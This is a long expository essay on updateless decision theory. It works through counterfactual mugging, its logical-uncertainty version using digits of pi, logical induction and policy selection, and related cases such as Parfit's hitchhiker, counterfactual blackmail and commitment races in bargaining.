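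One reader of Nesov's original post proposed doing whatever your past self would have committed to, given perfect knowledge and your present preferences. The reader then noticed that a past self with perfect knowledge would have known that the coin would land tails. The next proposal was to pay if your past self could have learned some fact that would have led it to commit to paying. This doesn't settle whether to pay, because a past self that learned only the terms of Omega's offer would have committed to paying, while one that also learned the result would have committed to refusing.

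Deferring to your past self leads you to pay only if you imagine a past self that knew the terms of the offer but not how the coin landed. Your actual past self knew neither. You would be deferring to an adviser you had made up, and you would need a reason to prefer it to one that also knew the result.

Sometimes the agent's actual past does give it a reason to pay. Its past self may never have heard of Omega but may still have resolved to stick to any gamble worth accepting in advance. An agent that honours this resolution follows a decision its past self really made. If the resolution changed how the agent makes decisions, Armstrong's argument doesn't apply, because the change came before the agent learned the result. A designer who built the agent before the toss and would share its winnings would also have wanted it to pay. But if the designer never thought to build it that way, the agent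 has a reason to pay only if it cares what its designer would have wanted.

An agent may have no past self that didn't know the result of the toss. Another LessWrong contributor imagined that Omega tossed the coin a million years ago, and that heads would have made the sky green from then on. Everyone who has ever lived has seen that the sky is blue. The contributor at first concluded that nobody should pay, because nobody had ever had an incentive to become a person who pays. That conclusion was premature, because people who knew the colour of the sky still didn't know which colour Omega would reward. Someone who thought about such offers in general could have expected to win about half the time, and so would have had an incentive to commit to paying.

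The contributor later decided that you should pay after all, but for a different reason. The people who might have grown up under a green sky would reason as we do. If they ignored worlds in which they didn't exist, Omega's forecast of their choices could do a lot of harm in those worlds. This argument for updateless choice doesn't appeal to a past self.

Armstrong considers a case with no predecessor. Suppose Omega tells you that there was an even chance that someone with radically different values would have been born in your place. If the two of you could have negotiated before either existed, you might have agreed that whoever was born would do something for the other's values. Armstrong doesn't think you should now honour this deal, because it insures you against never existing, and from the first moment you exist you can only lose by it.

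He allows two exceptions. Honouring the deal might be profitable if many other agents enforced such deals. It might also make sense if every possible world were real and you cared about what happened in the others, because you would then have someone to trade with. In both cases, honouring the deal would benefit you or something you care about in a world that exists.

Armstrong's deal is also less attractive than Omega's offer in that the person who might have been born in your place does not have your values, while the person who would have received Omega's $10,000 on heads does. You could therefore turn down Armstrong's deal and still pay Omega.

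Armstrong adds that even if FDT agents ought for some abstract reason to accept the deal, an agent that hadn't accepted would never want to change its mind. But that doesn't show the agent is right. A CDT agent that Omega examined on Monday doesn't want to change its mind on Tuesday either, and Armstrong thinks that agent is making a mistake. He can reply that the CDT agent overlooks a correlation with a forecast that could still affect its money, whereas the surprised agent overlooks nothing that could still benefit it. The distinction is fair provided only benefits in the actual world count. An updateless agent rejects that condition, so Armstrong's argument gives it no reason to refuse.

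### A mugger who rewards refusal

An agent that defers to an imagined past self must also decide whether that self knew which mugger would come. No-mega, the opposite mugger from the comments on Nesov's post, gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let p again be the probability that No-mega comes instead of Omega. If the past self thought p was above about 33.1% (4,950/14,950), it would have preferred its later self to refuse to pay Omega.

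The usual reply is that No-mega no longer matters because Omega has arrived. But the agent also knows that the coin landed tails, and it is deferring to a past self that didn't know that. If it ignores the result of the toss, it needs a reason not to ignore who its visitor is. It has one if its past self really expected Omega or adopted a rule specifically about Omega. If the past self is only imagined, the agent can get either answer by choosing what that past self knew.

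If the two muggers are equally likely (p = 1/2), a policy of refusing is worth $5,000 and a policy of paying $2,475, so this assumption doesn't help the case for paying. Refusing does so well partly because No-mega rewards every refuser, whereas Omega rewards payers only on heads. If No-mega also tossed a coin and paid only on heads, the threshold would rise to about 49.7%.

It can also be far lower. Another reader imagined a mugger that scans people's brains, gives $1 million to those who haven't committed themselves, and empties the bank accounts of those who have committed to paying Omega. Even if we ignore the emptied accounts, a predecessor would have preferred not to commit if the probability of meeting this mugger was above about 0.5%. The predecessor might have had good reason to think such muggers much rarer than Omega. People reward those they expect to pay their debts, for example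 by lending to them, and it is hard to see why anyone would offer a prize for refusing Omega. But the agent can defer to its predecessor only if the predecessor had already made this judgement about the world.

Whether an agent wins No-mega's prize also depends on exactly what No-mega asks. One reader pointed out that someone who had never heard of No-mega would have no reason to refuse Omega. Such a person could win the prize only if No-mega asked what they would do if they knew about No-mega. If No-mega asks what they would do without that knowledge, it will predict that they would pay Omega, so it will give them nothing.

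Suppose, finally, that both muggers make their predictions by simulation. To find out whether you would refuse Omega, No-mega runs a copy of you that seems to be facing Omega after tails. When you hear the request, you could be the real agent or Omega's copy, each with a credence of (1 − p)/2, or No-mega's copy, with a credence of p. If you are No-mega's copy, paying loses the real agent $10,000. A CDT agent therefore values paying at

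[(1 − p)/2 × $10,000] − [(1 − p)/2 × $100] − (p × $10,000) = $4,950(1 − p) − $10,000p.

This is positive only when p is below about 33.1%, the same threshold as before. So an agent that pays because it may be a simulation can't dismiss No-mega by saying that Omega has arrived, since a copy of the agent simulated by No-mega would say the same. If both muggers only make forecasts, a CDT or EDT agent can rule out No-mega as soon as Omega speaks, but it can also rule out heads, so it refuses to pay.

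## A mugging that turns on a mathematical fact

In the coin version, the past self knew Omega's terms but hadn't observed how the coin fell. Later in 2009, Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, so what the past self lacks is a calculation. If the digit is even, which corresponds to tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, which corresponds to heads, Omega pays $10,000, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been even. Suppose the digit is so far along that the agent can't calculate it when it makes its plans, but can by the time Omega asks for the money.

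### From an even bet to an impossible reward

Five of the ten digits are odd, so an agent that hasn't done the calculation should treat odd and even as equally likely. The policy of paying is then worth $4,950, as before. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an artificial agent that has to write a program to face Omega in its place. The agent can't calculate the millionth digit of pi, but its program will be able to. All that matters about the program is whether it pays when asked, so writing one that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.

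The odds are even only if Omega chose the digit fairly. An Omega that knew the digits of pi could pick an even one every time and collect $100 from everyone willing to pay. Nesov ruled this out by stipulating that Omega's decision to play doesn't depend on the digit. In the comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, one reader imagined an Omega that rewards you if the ten-billionth digit is 0, 2 or 5. It chose these numbers because people have ten fingers, and it decided between rewarding and punishing you by a rule about the letters in those two words. Another reader would treat this as a 30% chance after verifying that Omega had no other reason for its choices.

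The later self does the calculation and finds an 8. A tossed coin might have landed the other way, but that digit of pi could no more have been odd than 2 + 2 could have been 5. If the agent keeps to the bet its earlier self accepted, it pays for a $10,000 reward that it can prove was impossible.

Some readers saw nothing special in this. If a safe contains an ordinary fact about the world, and you can open it only by solving a mathematical problem, your ignorance of what is in the safe feels exactly like your ignorance of the solution. Nesov likewise wanted his example to break the habit of thinking that a coin could land either way while a logical truth couldn't. But one practical difference is that you, and any copy of you, can learn the digit just by thinking.

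### A copy that can check what Omega says

The exchange between Wei Dai and Nesov that led to Nesov's post centred on this difference. Dai thought the agent should use the result of its own calculation. Suppose that when the digit is odd, Omega runs a faithful copy of the agent and tells the copy that the digit is even. The copy does the calculation, gets an odd digit, and pays, so Omega gives the real agent $10,000. If the digit is even, the real agent calculates this and refuses to pay. This policy is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 ex ante, which is $50 more than always paying.

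The agent couldn't do this with a coin, because a copy can't see how the coin fell. Pi is the same inside a simulation as outside it, so the agent can tell from the calculation which instance it is. A CDT agent that began with a credence of 1/2 that it was the copy becomes certain whether it is. It pays if it is the copy and refuses if it is real, and no policy does better.

Nesov replied that Omega is asking what the agent would do if the digit were even, not what it will in fact do. The 10,001st decimal digit of pi is a 5, and Nesov imagined an agent whose program pays only if that digit is odd. The program pays when run as written, but Omega first replaces the step that checks the digit with the answer "not odd". The altered program refuses, so Omega withholds the $10,000.

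The table gives the ex ante value of two policies under three methods that Omega might use when the digit is odd.

| Omega's method | Always pay | Calculate the digit and pay only if it is odd |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a faithful copy and tells it the digit is even | $4,950 | $5,000 |
| Runs a copy after altering its calculation to give "even" | $4,950 | $0 |
| Works out what the altered program would do, without running it | $4,950 | $0 |

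Dai noticed that the altered copy brings back the old uncertainty. An agent whose calculation gives "even" might be the real agent facing an even digit or a copy that Omega has tampered with. Dai thought that such an agent should act as if it didn't know the digit, and pay. A CDT agent can reason this way too. If it gives each possibility a credence of 1/2, it values paying at $4,950.

This result requires the agent to doubt its own arithmetic. If Omega works out what the altered program would do without running it, no instance of the agent gets a false answer, so the agent can trust its calculation, and both CDT and EDT recommend refusing. A CDT agent had a reason to pay in the coin version if Omega might be running a copy of it, but when the mugging depends on a digit of pi, Omega must also corrupt the copy's reasoning.

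### What does "if the digit were even" mean?

Omega's alteration is easy to describe when the program has a single step that checks the digit. One reader asked Nesov whether he would still pay if Omega's question were about the number 0, and how anyone could work out what would follow if 0 were odd. Nesov answered that it is fairly easy to find the places where a remote digit of pi matters, because the digit is independent of most of what an agent knows, whereas whether 1 is even matters almost everywhere.

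Another reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. In ordinary long multiplication, the answer is 38. But a machine that multiplies in binary may never look up 3 × 3, so there is no obvious place to make the change. Omega's forecast could therefore depend on how the agent does arithmetic.

Nesov also suggested letting the position of the digit vary. Suppose Omega tosses a coin to choose between the 10,000th digit, which is an 8, and the 10,001st, which is a 5. "If the digit were even" then means "if Omega had chosen the 10,000th". A faithful copy told this position will calculate an 8, as the real agent would, so Omega doesn't have to alter anything. But this change makes the problem an ordinary counterfactual mugging with a coin.

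Readers of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* proposed a rule based on proof length. If the digit is odd, then "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true, because anything follows from a falsehood. (Schwarz's technical objection to FDT relied on the same fact.) Omega could go by whichever statement has the shorter proof. If the agent simply pays when asked, the first statement has a short proof, whereas the second can be proved only by showing that the digit is odd. The rule fails if the digit is very easy to calculate, because both statements then have equally short proofs. One reader thought it wrong to penalise the agent for that, but suggested that a mathematical fact might stand in for a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent.

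The agent may not know whether a fact is hard enough. If it can't prove what the digit is, it also can't prove that a slightly longer proof wouldn't settle the question. It might still make a good guess, since people rely on certain calculations being hard whenever they use encryption.

None of these puzzles affects an agent that pays without consulting the digit, so the "always pay" column of the table never changes. Why, then, doesn't the earlier self instruct the later one to ignore the digit?

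### A weaker self in charge of a stronger one

This instruction would be enough for a single mugging that the earlier self foresees, but the mathematician Scott Garrabrant explains why it doesn't work as a general method. In the models where updateless choice is well defined, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only by observation, so it begins as capable as it will ever be. It can write out a complete policy, such as "on tails, pay", and its later selves can follow it without thinking.

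An agent that learns mathematics becomes more capable over time. Its early self can't list every theorem it might one day prove and decide what to do about each, so it has to choose a complicated program for its later self to run, without understanding everything the program will do. Garrabrant counts this as a problem of "robust delegation", in which a limited agent tries to get a more powerful one to do what it wants. In most applications, the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI.

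An early self has a harder task here than a predecessor that could simulate its later self. If it could run the later self's reasoning, it would already know the digit. It also can't fully predict what the later self will do, because that may depend on theorems the early self hasn't thought of.

The early self also wants the later self to use the digit for some purposes. If a bookmaker offers a bet on whether the digit is odd, the later self should calculate the digit and bet accordingly, but if Omega asks for $100, it should pay regardless of the digit. Many cases fall between these two that the early self can't anticipate, and a rule to ignore all new mathematics would leave the agent as weak as it was at the start.

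### Universal induction

An early self needs a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it can't yet prove. Logical induction does this by treating each statement as a stock whose price is its probability, while a slow process proves more and more theorems. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) defines it by the condition that no reasonably fast trader who risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits at these prices. If the distant digits of pi look random to such traders, the price of "this digit is odd" settles near 1/2.

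*Universal Inductors* describes a related method, universal induction, which researchers expected to be a better framework for thinking about agents that are updateless about mathematics. A universal inductor is a logical inductor that is given no theorems, and its prices must form a proper probability distribution at every stage. It learns about a mathematical theory by conditioning on the theory's theorems, as it might condition on observations.

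One attempt to build such an agent failed because a powerful universal inductor's probabilities already reflect the digits of pi. The inductor gives more weight to sequences that a short program can produce. A short program can print the digits of pi, but a sequence that matches pi for a million places and then departs from it needs a longer program. Once the inductor has seen enough digits, it confidently expects the correct ones to follow, even if nobody has told it about pi. It is uncertain about which theory describes its world, but not about the results of calculations. Even early on, an agent that reasons this way would never have thought the distant digit was as likely to be odd as even.

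*Doubts about Updatelessness* works out what this inductor does when Omega asks for money. If the digit is even, the inductor expects to lose by paying, so it refuses. If the digit is odd, it adopts a policy of paying when told that the digit is even, because this costs it almost nothing and wins the reward. It does what Dai recommended, and it can expect the same $5,000 as long as Omega's prediction doesn't change what it knows about pi.

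Omega would find it difficult to change the inductor's beliefs about pi. The inductor's prices reflect the trades of every fast program, including programs that calculate pi by undiscovered methods, in encrypted form, or with checks that report an error if anyone interferes. To make all of them calculate an even digit, Omega would have to falsify more and more of mathematics. If it alters only the calculations it recognises, its prediction depends on how well the others are hidden. Suppose the digit is odd, and two inductors each pay only if they calculate an odd digit. Omega overlooks most of the first one's calculations, predicts that it would pay, and gives it $10,000. Omega finds and alters the second one's calculations, predicts that it would refuse, and gives it nothing.

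*Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that this version of the problem is unfair, because Omega rewards how an agent thinks rather than what it does. That is a good reason not to judge theories by how an inductor performs here. But an agent that pays unconditionally would get the $10,000 in either case, so the unfairness doesn't show that paying is a bad policy.

### Letting an early stage of reasoning choose the policy

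In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski proposed stopping a logical inductor early, before it knows the digit, and using its beliefs at that stage to choose a policy. A policy here is a program that decides how to act on the inductor's later, better beliefs. In the mugging, the early beliefs give an odd digit a probability of about 1/2, so the agent chooses a policy of paying. In a bet on the digit, the agent can choose a policy of waiting for the calculation and betting on the result.

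The agent pays Omega only if the digit is too hard for the early stage to calculate. Stopping the inductor earlier would make the agent pay for easier facts too, but would leave it with worse beliefs about everything else. Logical induction guarantees good beliefs in the long run but almost nothing about the first stages. A very early stage might not yet have sensible beliefs about Omega's offer, or even basic arithmetic, and could choose an absurd policy that all later stages must follow.

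Many facts don't go from unknown to known in one step. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if a certain huge number is prime and pays $10,000 if it isn't. Each quick test that the number passes makes it more likely to be prime. A stage that still sees a 5% chance that it isn't prime values paying at

0.05 × $10,000 − 0.95 × $100 = $405.

After a few more tests this chance might be 0.5%, and the expected value of paying would be 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50. Whether the agent pays depends on how many tests it runs before choosing a policy, and Demski has no principled way to set that number. He calls policy selection "a dirty trick", though one that solves more problems than the alternatives.

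It doesn't solve all of them. Demski's agent occasionally acts at random so that it keeps learning. He describes a troll who blows up a bridge only if the agent crosses it during one of these experiments. Crossing deliberately is safe, but every experimental crossing ends in an explosion, which makes crossing look dangerous. Demski sketches a proof that the agent eventually stops crossing even if it started with good beliefs, however slowly the early stage grows. He hadn't checked the proof in detail, and one reader doubted it.

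Even if you add more stages, each of which chooses how to use the next, you still have to decide where to start. A later commenter on Demski's post argued that no general solution is possible. A stage has learned too little if its beliefs are foolish and too much if it refuses Omega. Unless you happen to start with the right beliefs, you can't know in advance which facts to learn before choosing a policy without having already thought about those facts.

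Some kinds of later knowledge are safe to use, though. *Doubts about Updatelessness* gives an example in which a clue correctly indicates the result 75% of the time. Suppose the reward is only $200. Always paying is worth 0.5 × $200 − 0.5 × $100 = $50. An agent that looks at the clue can refuse when it points to "even" and pay when it points to "odd", which is worth

0.5 × (0.75 × $200 − 0.25 × $100) = $62.50.

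This works only if Omega keeps the clue the same when it considers what the agent would do if the digit were even. If Omega changes the clue to match the digit, the agent should choose its policy before looking at the clue. So the agent should learn everything that Omega holds fixed and then choose a policy for the rest. This advice assumes we can say what else would be different if the digit were different.

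By 2019, Demski had become more doubtful. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he wrote that thinking longer is itself a kind of updating, so an updateless agent that thinks before choosing is already not fully updateless. He still favoured updateless choice for coins but said it didn't seem to make sense for mathematics, and he was uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

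### How long should the agent keep paying?

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a case where Omega returns every week with the same offer about the same digit. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100 each time. If the digit is odd, Omega pays $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid. An updateless agent keeps paying forever, because the bet is as good the hundredth time as the first. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish after a hundred weeks, having given up $10,000 for the sake of a world that couldn't exist.

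He considers a rule he calls "Eventual Learning". The agent chooses as one of its earlier selves would have wanted, but as time passes it consults a more recent one. Eventually that self will know the digit, and the agent will stop paying. If this happens after 100 weeks, the policy has an ex ante value of 100 × $4,950 = $495,000, and each further week of paying would have added another $4,950. By the original self's standard, the rule gives up more value the longer Omega keeps coming.

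Demski's case for accepting this loss is that an agent must learn what world it is in before it can recognise a counterfactual mugging. To learn, it has to start with very broad beliefs, which will include some strange worlds. He imagines one run by lizards who reward people for refusing Omega, much as No-mega does. An agent that never stops giving weight to the lizards may never pay Omega, even after years on Earth. Demski claims that an agent that can't learn has a serious fault, though he doesn't claim that Eventual Learning is a requirement of rationality. An updateless agent could answer that its early beliefs about lizards were its best estimate at the time, but that defence is weak if it knew almost nothing then.

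He also sketches a compromise in which the versions of you in the odd and even cases bargain over how often to pay. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will come five times. If you maximise the product of your final wealth in the two cases, you pay twice, since $20,500 × $300 is more than any other number of payments gives. However, the two versions have no obvious reason to bargain, because the one in the even case can only lose money to Omega.

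A newer series of posts, *UDT1.01*, tries to adapt updateless choice to agents with limited computing power. When an act matters only because of its effects in another possible world, the agent defers to its latest past self that didn't know which world was actual. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* gives reasons for choosing this self. An earlier self would rather learn more before committing, and a later one would consider the matter settled. Deferring to a self that had found a different digit wouldn't help either, because there is no objective fact about what the agent would believe if pi were different. The agent can override its past self if the losses from deferring turn out to be much greater than that self expected.

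Under this rule, the agent pays when the fact is a digit of pi that it calculates in one go, because its last self before the result gave even odds. The right choice is less clear for the huge number, where the last self that was still unsure might have put the chance of a reward at 5% or 0.5%. The series includes an algorithm, but according to the post on deference, its author couldn't yet combine the theory with a logical inductor.

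A commenter on Demski's 2024 post proposes that an agent keep its original beliefs about physics but learn from experience about logic. That fits the common feeling that one might pay after a coin toss but not after finding an 8. But if one Omega tosses a coin to choose between the 10,000th and 10,001st digits, the outcome depends on physics, while if another always uses the 10,000th, it depends only on logic. An agent that hasn't calculated either digit has even odds and an expected $4,950 with both. Under the commenter's proposal, it would pay the Omega that tosses a coin and eventually refuse the other, even if both asked for $100 because of the same 8.

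## The same problem in card games, rescue, blackmail and bargaining

Nobody is likely to meet Omega, but people often respond to what you would do in a situation that doesn't arise. This can give you a reason to accept a loss even when nobody has simulated you.

### Keeping a secret at cards

In 2018, Scott Garrabrant posted a card game on LessWrong that *Embedded Agency* describes as equivalent to the counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she has. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high. They play only once, and Bob can't see Alice's face from the other room, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

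Bob does best by reporting his true probability that the card is high. If he believes this probability is q and reports p, his expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. Alice wants the probability he reports to be as low as possible. She has four possible policies, and the table assumes that Bob knows which one she follows.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
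|---|---|---|---|
| Show neither card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show only a low card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show only a high card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show either card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

If Alice shows only low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, but if she never shows a card, he has to say that the probability of a high card is 1/2. His probability averages 1/2 over the two cards under every policy. Alice loses the square of that probability, so she does best on average by never showing a card, which keeps it at 1/2.

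Suppose Alice holds a low card. Showing it costs her nothing, and hiding it costs her 25 cents. A CDT agent shows it. So does an EDT agent, because it knows the card is low and Bob will say 0 once he sees it. An updateless agent hides the card and loses 25 cents, because the same policy would have reduced its loss from $1 to 25 cents if the card had been high. The low card corresponds to tails and the high card to heads. Always hiding the card gains 0.5 × 75 − 0.5 × 25 = 25 cents on average.

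Alice's average loss rises if she shows even some of her low cards. If she shows a low card with probability r and always hides a high one, she loses 0.5/(2 − r) dollars on average. Showing half of her low cards raises the loss from 25 cents to about 33 cents, because Bob becomes more confident that a hidden card is high.

Bob doesn't need to run a copy of Alice for any of this, but he does need to know her habits fairly well. Suppose he predicts whether she would show a low card and trusts his prediction completely. Hiding is then the better policy only if he is right more than about 78% of the time, whereas Omega had to be right only 50.5% of the time. The threshold is higher partly because the possible saving is only three times the cost, not a hundred times. Also, if Bob wrongly thinks that Alice shows her low cards, he will be certain that any card she hides is high, even when it is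 low. If he assumes this about everyone, Alice's habits don't affect what he says, and she should show a low card.

Garrabrant liked this version because there is no Omega to distrust. Alice creates the mugging herself by trying to keep a secret. An office that will "neither confirm nor deny" a harmless rumour is in a similar position, since if it denied every false rumour, its silence would confirm the true ones. The office also has a reputation to protect, because it will face more questions later. Alice plays only once, so her only reason to hide a low card is that she might have drawn a high one.

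### Parfit's hitchhiker

Another well-known problem is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are stranded in a desert with no cash. A driver who is an excellent judge of people will take you to town if he expects you to withdraw $100 there and give it to him. Otherwise he will leave you behind. He expects you to pay, so he drives you to town. Should you now pay him?

As in the mugging, the prediction has already had its effect, so paying can't bring any benefit. A CDT agent keeps the $100, and so does an EDT agent, because it can see that it is already in town. An accurate driver foresees this and leaves them both in the desert. If rescue is worth $1 million to you, then when you are stranded, a policy of paying is worth $999,900 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so an updateless agent pays.

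In the hitchhiker case, unlike the mugging, the person who pays is also the person who benefits. Demski drew this distinction in *Two Types of Updatelessness*, calling a case "all-upside" if the gains go to the agent making the choice and "mixed-upside" if they go to other possible selves. LessWrong's entry *Counterfactual Mugging* counts both the hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem as all-upside.

The distinction affects how much the case for paying depends on your prior beliefs. Paying Omega is a good policy only if you gave heads a probability of more than about 1%, but paying the driver is a good policy however unlikely you thought you were to end up in the desert. If you gave ending up there a probability of s, a policy of paying was worth s × $999,900, which is positive for any s above zero.

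A commenter on Demski's post thought that the gains go to a different possible self in both types of case, and that the real difference is whether another choice could have kept you out of your present situation. People who would refuse to pay a driver who is never wrong never reach town, but people who would refuse Omega still see tails half the time. Demski agreed, and added that the policy of paying rules out some possible worlds in either case, which is definitely an improvement with the driver but a gamble with Omega.

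This contrast is less sharp if the driver sometimes makes mistakes. Someone he misjudges can get a ride and keep the $100, so a person in town who is thinking of refusing may be someone he misjudged. But being someone who pays still greatly improves a person's chance of a ride.

Demski notes that a decision theory can handle all-upside cases without handling mixed-upside ones, and gives an example of such a theory. He thinks no natural theory is likely to do the reverse. Someone who finds it obvious that you should pay the driver can therefore refuse to pay Omega without being inconsistent.

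*Embedded Agency* describes a more ordinary version of the hitchhiker problem. An interviewer wants to hire a security guard with too much integrity to steal, even if the guard could get away with it. If the interviewer is good enough at judging character, a candidate who would steal won't get the job. The example also shows how experience can mislead an agent that learns by occasionally acting at random. The interviewer can't foresee a single random theft and may not think it worth punishing, so stealing looks profitable to the agent, even though a habit of stealing would have kept it from getting the job.

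### When a prediction of payment invites the demand

In the next case, the better policy is to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. An honest researcher has its source code, can predict its behaviour perfectly, and has written a virus that would crash the market, costing him and the agent at least $150 million each. If he releases the virus, it will stay dormant for a day, and he will deactivate it only if the agent sends him $100 million. He is very averse to risk, so he will release it only if he is quite sure the agent will pay.

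Once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so CDT and EDT agents both pay. The researcher releases the virus because he foresees this, and he never releases it against an agent that would refuse.

The table compares this problem, called counterfactual blackmail, with the mugging and the hitchhiker. The "once asked" columns leave out anything the agent has already gained or can no longer gain.

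| Problem | Paying once asked | Refusing once asked | Ex ante value of paying | Ex ante value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | −$100 | $0 | +$4,950 | $0 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | −$100 | $0 | +$999,900 | $0 |
| Counterfactual blackmail | −$100 million | −$150 million | −$100 million | $0 |

An updateless agent compares the last two columns, so it pays Omega and the driver but refuses to pay the blackmailer. An agent that compares the two columns before those makes the opposite choice in every row.

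A reputation for paying would help you in the mugging but hurt you in the blackmail, if the predictor knew of it. Omega's request doesn't depend on its prediction, and you can earn the reward if it predicts that you will pay. The researcher makes his demand only if he predicts that you will pay, and you get nothing in return.

Refusing remains the better policy if the researcher makes some mistakes, as long as he is right about an agent more than 60% of the time. If he is right with probability a, an agent that pays loses $100 million × a on average, and one that refuses loses $150 million × (1 − a). But if he released the virus against everyone, refusing would not deter him and would cost $50 million more than paying. By Schwarz's standard, only this second comparison counts.

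A simulation would change the CDT agent's choice here, as it did in the mugging. Suppose the researcher makes his prediction by running a copy of the agent and showing it a fake demand. An agent that expects to pay then has a credence of 1/2 that it is the copy. If it is the copy, refusing saves the real agent $100 million. If it is real, refusing costs an extra $50 million. Refusing is therefore worth

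0.5 × $100 million − 0.5 × $50 million = +$25 million.

So a CDT agent that cares about its original refuses if the researcher runs a copy, and pays if he only reads its code.

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a blackmailer who can exploit an EDT agent but not a CDT agent. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the agent would pay him $100 million after receiving a certain message. He sends the message if there is no scandal and he predicts the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts it would refuse. The message explains all this without revealing which case holds.

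An EDT agent that receives the message pays, because it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But paying can't prevent a scandal. An agent that pays receives the message 99.6% of the time and loses $100.2 million on average, including its losses from real scandals. An agent that refuses loses only $0.6 million on average, all of it from scandals that would have happened anyway. A CDT agent refuses because its payment has no effect on the scandal, and an updateless agent refuses because that is the better policy.

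### When both sides can commit themselves

The agent deters the first blackmailer because the blackmailer decides what to do by predicting the agent. If the agent decided by predicting the blackmailer instead, the blackmailer could adopt a policy of releasing the virus against everyone, and the agent would give in. Each would prefer to be the one whose policy is already fixed.

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that situations equivalent to the mugging are normal when agents with conflicting goals can predict each other, even though we will almost certainly never face Omega's offer itself. His example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants to drive on while the other swerves, but if neither swerves, they crash.

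An example with money makes the connection clearer. Two agents have to divide $100. Each can commit itself to demanding $90 or can wait to see what the other does. If both wait, they get $50 each. If only one commits, the other gives in, and they get $90 and $10. If both commit, they fight and lose $100 each. Suppose each agent is 80% confident that the other will wait. The expected values are

- Commit: 0.8 × $90 − 0.2 × $100 = $52
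- Wait: 0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $10 = $42

Both agents commit, and both lose $100. Each followed the policy with the highest ex ante value given its own beliefs, but those beliefs were incompatible because each agent expected the other to wait.

An agent that learns its rival has also committed is in the same position as one that has seen tails. Backing down would give it $10, and fighting would cost it $100. Its only reason to fight is the extra $40 it would have gained if the rival had waited. An agent that would back down couldn't have gained that $40, because a rival that could predict this would have demanded $90 itself. An updateless agent therefore fights, and ends up $110 worse off than if it had backed down, because of a case it knows didn't happen.

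Soto sees this as a trade-off between learning and bargaining strength. An agent that adapts to its rival avoids the fight, but a rival that knows this can exploit it. Even thinking about what the rival might do can leave the agent open to exploitation, if its conclusions would make it give in. An agent that notices this may hurry to commit before it has thought much. It can't easily avoid the problem by learning everything and then choosing which facts to use, because that choice would depend on what it had learned.

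His main concern is bargaining between superintelligent AI systems. He thinks it is less than 50% likely that most of them will settle on the same degree of updatelessness and reliably avoid such fights. Competition might eliminate agents that stake everything on their early beliefs, but it might also eliminate agents that others can exploit. He doesn't know which effect would be stronger.

### Replies to Soto

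Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said his talk of agents being afraid to learn was partly a caricature. But an updateless agent still has to decide in advance which facts may change its behaviour, and agents with different prior beliefs will decide differently. In the example, each agent could read a full report on the other beforehand and still fight.

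Yudkowsky also expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to find a deal. Soto replied that this is a good assumption for tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing Go against a copy of yourself, which doesn't get easier as you improve. But both bargainers gain by avoiding a fight, while Go players can't both win. Greater intelligence could help bargainers reach an agreement as well as cheat each other, so Soto's comparison doesn't settle the matter.

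Another reader, like the commenter on Demski's 2024 post, proposed being updateless about observations but not about calculations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto doubted that its rivals would all give up the advantage of committing before they think. The reader then asked for a case where ignoring one's own calculations would help in bargaining, since Soto's examples seemed to show it leading to disaster. The $100 example is only a partial answer. Committing early gains the agent $10 on average if its 80% estimate is right, but an agent that has refused to think has little reason to trust its estimate.

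A third reader suggested offering a fair split and, if the other agent demands more, fighting just often enough to leave it worse off than if it had accepted. In the example, fighting 22% of the time would leave an agent that demands $90 with an average of $48.20, less than the $50 it would get from an even split. But the agent that fights back averages −$14.20, when it could have had $10 by giving in. Soto asked why it would want to do this once it knew that its rival had committed. As in counterfactual mugging, the loss is worth taking only for its effect in other cases, here on rivals that haven't committed. He added that a rival with a different idea of fairness might punish the agent's offer in the same way.

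One reader questioned whether agents could predict each other at all. To simulate another agent accurately, a predictor must know the agent's starting state and be able to run its reasoning about as fast and with about as much computation. In a contest, each agent can make this harder. A driver in Chicken might base the choice on obscure details of their whole life, scrambled by a formula, or on quantum randomness, which no opponent can predict. The driver needs little computation to follow one random path through a complicated procedure, but a predictor would have to explore every path.

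The reader applied this to the mugging. An agent that could convince Omega that it would pay, and then refuse, would make $50 more on average than one that always pays. The reader thought the agent would have the advantage over Omega unless Omega knew its entire history. But the agent loses that $50 if its evasiveness makes Omega just one percentage point less likely to predict payment, so an agent that wants the reward should make itself easy to predict.

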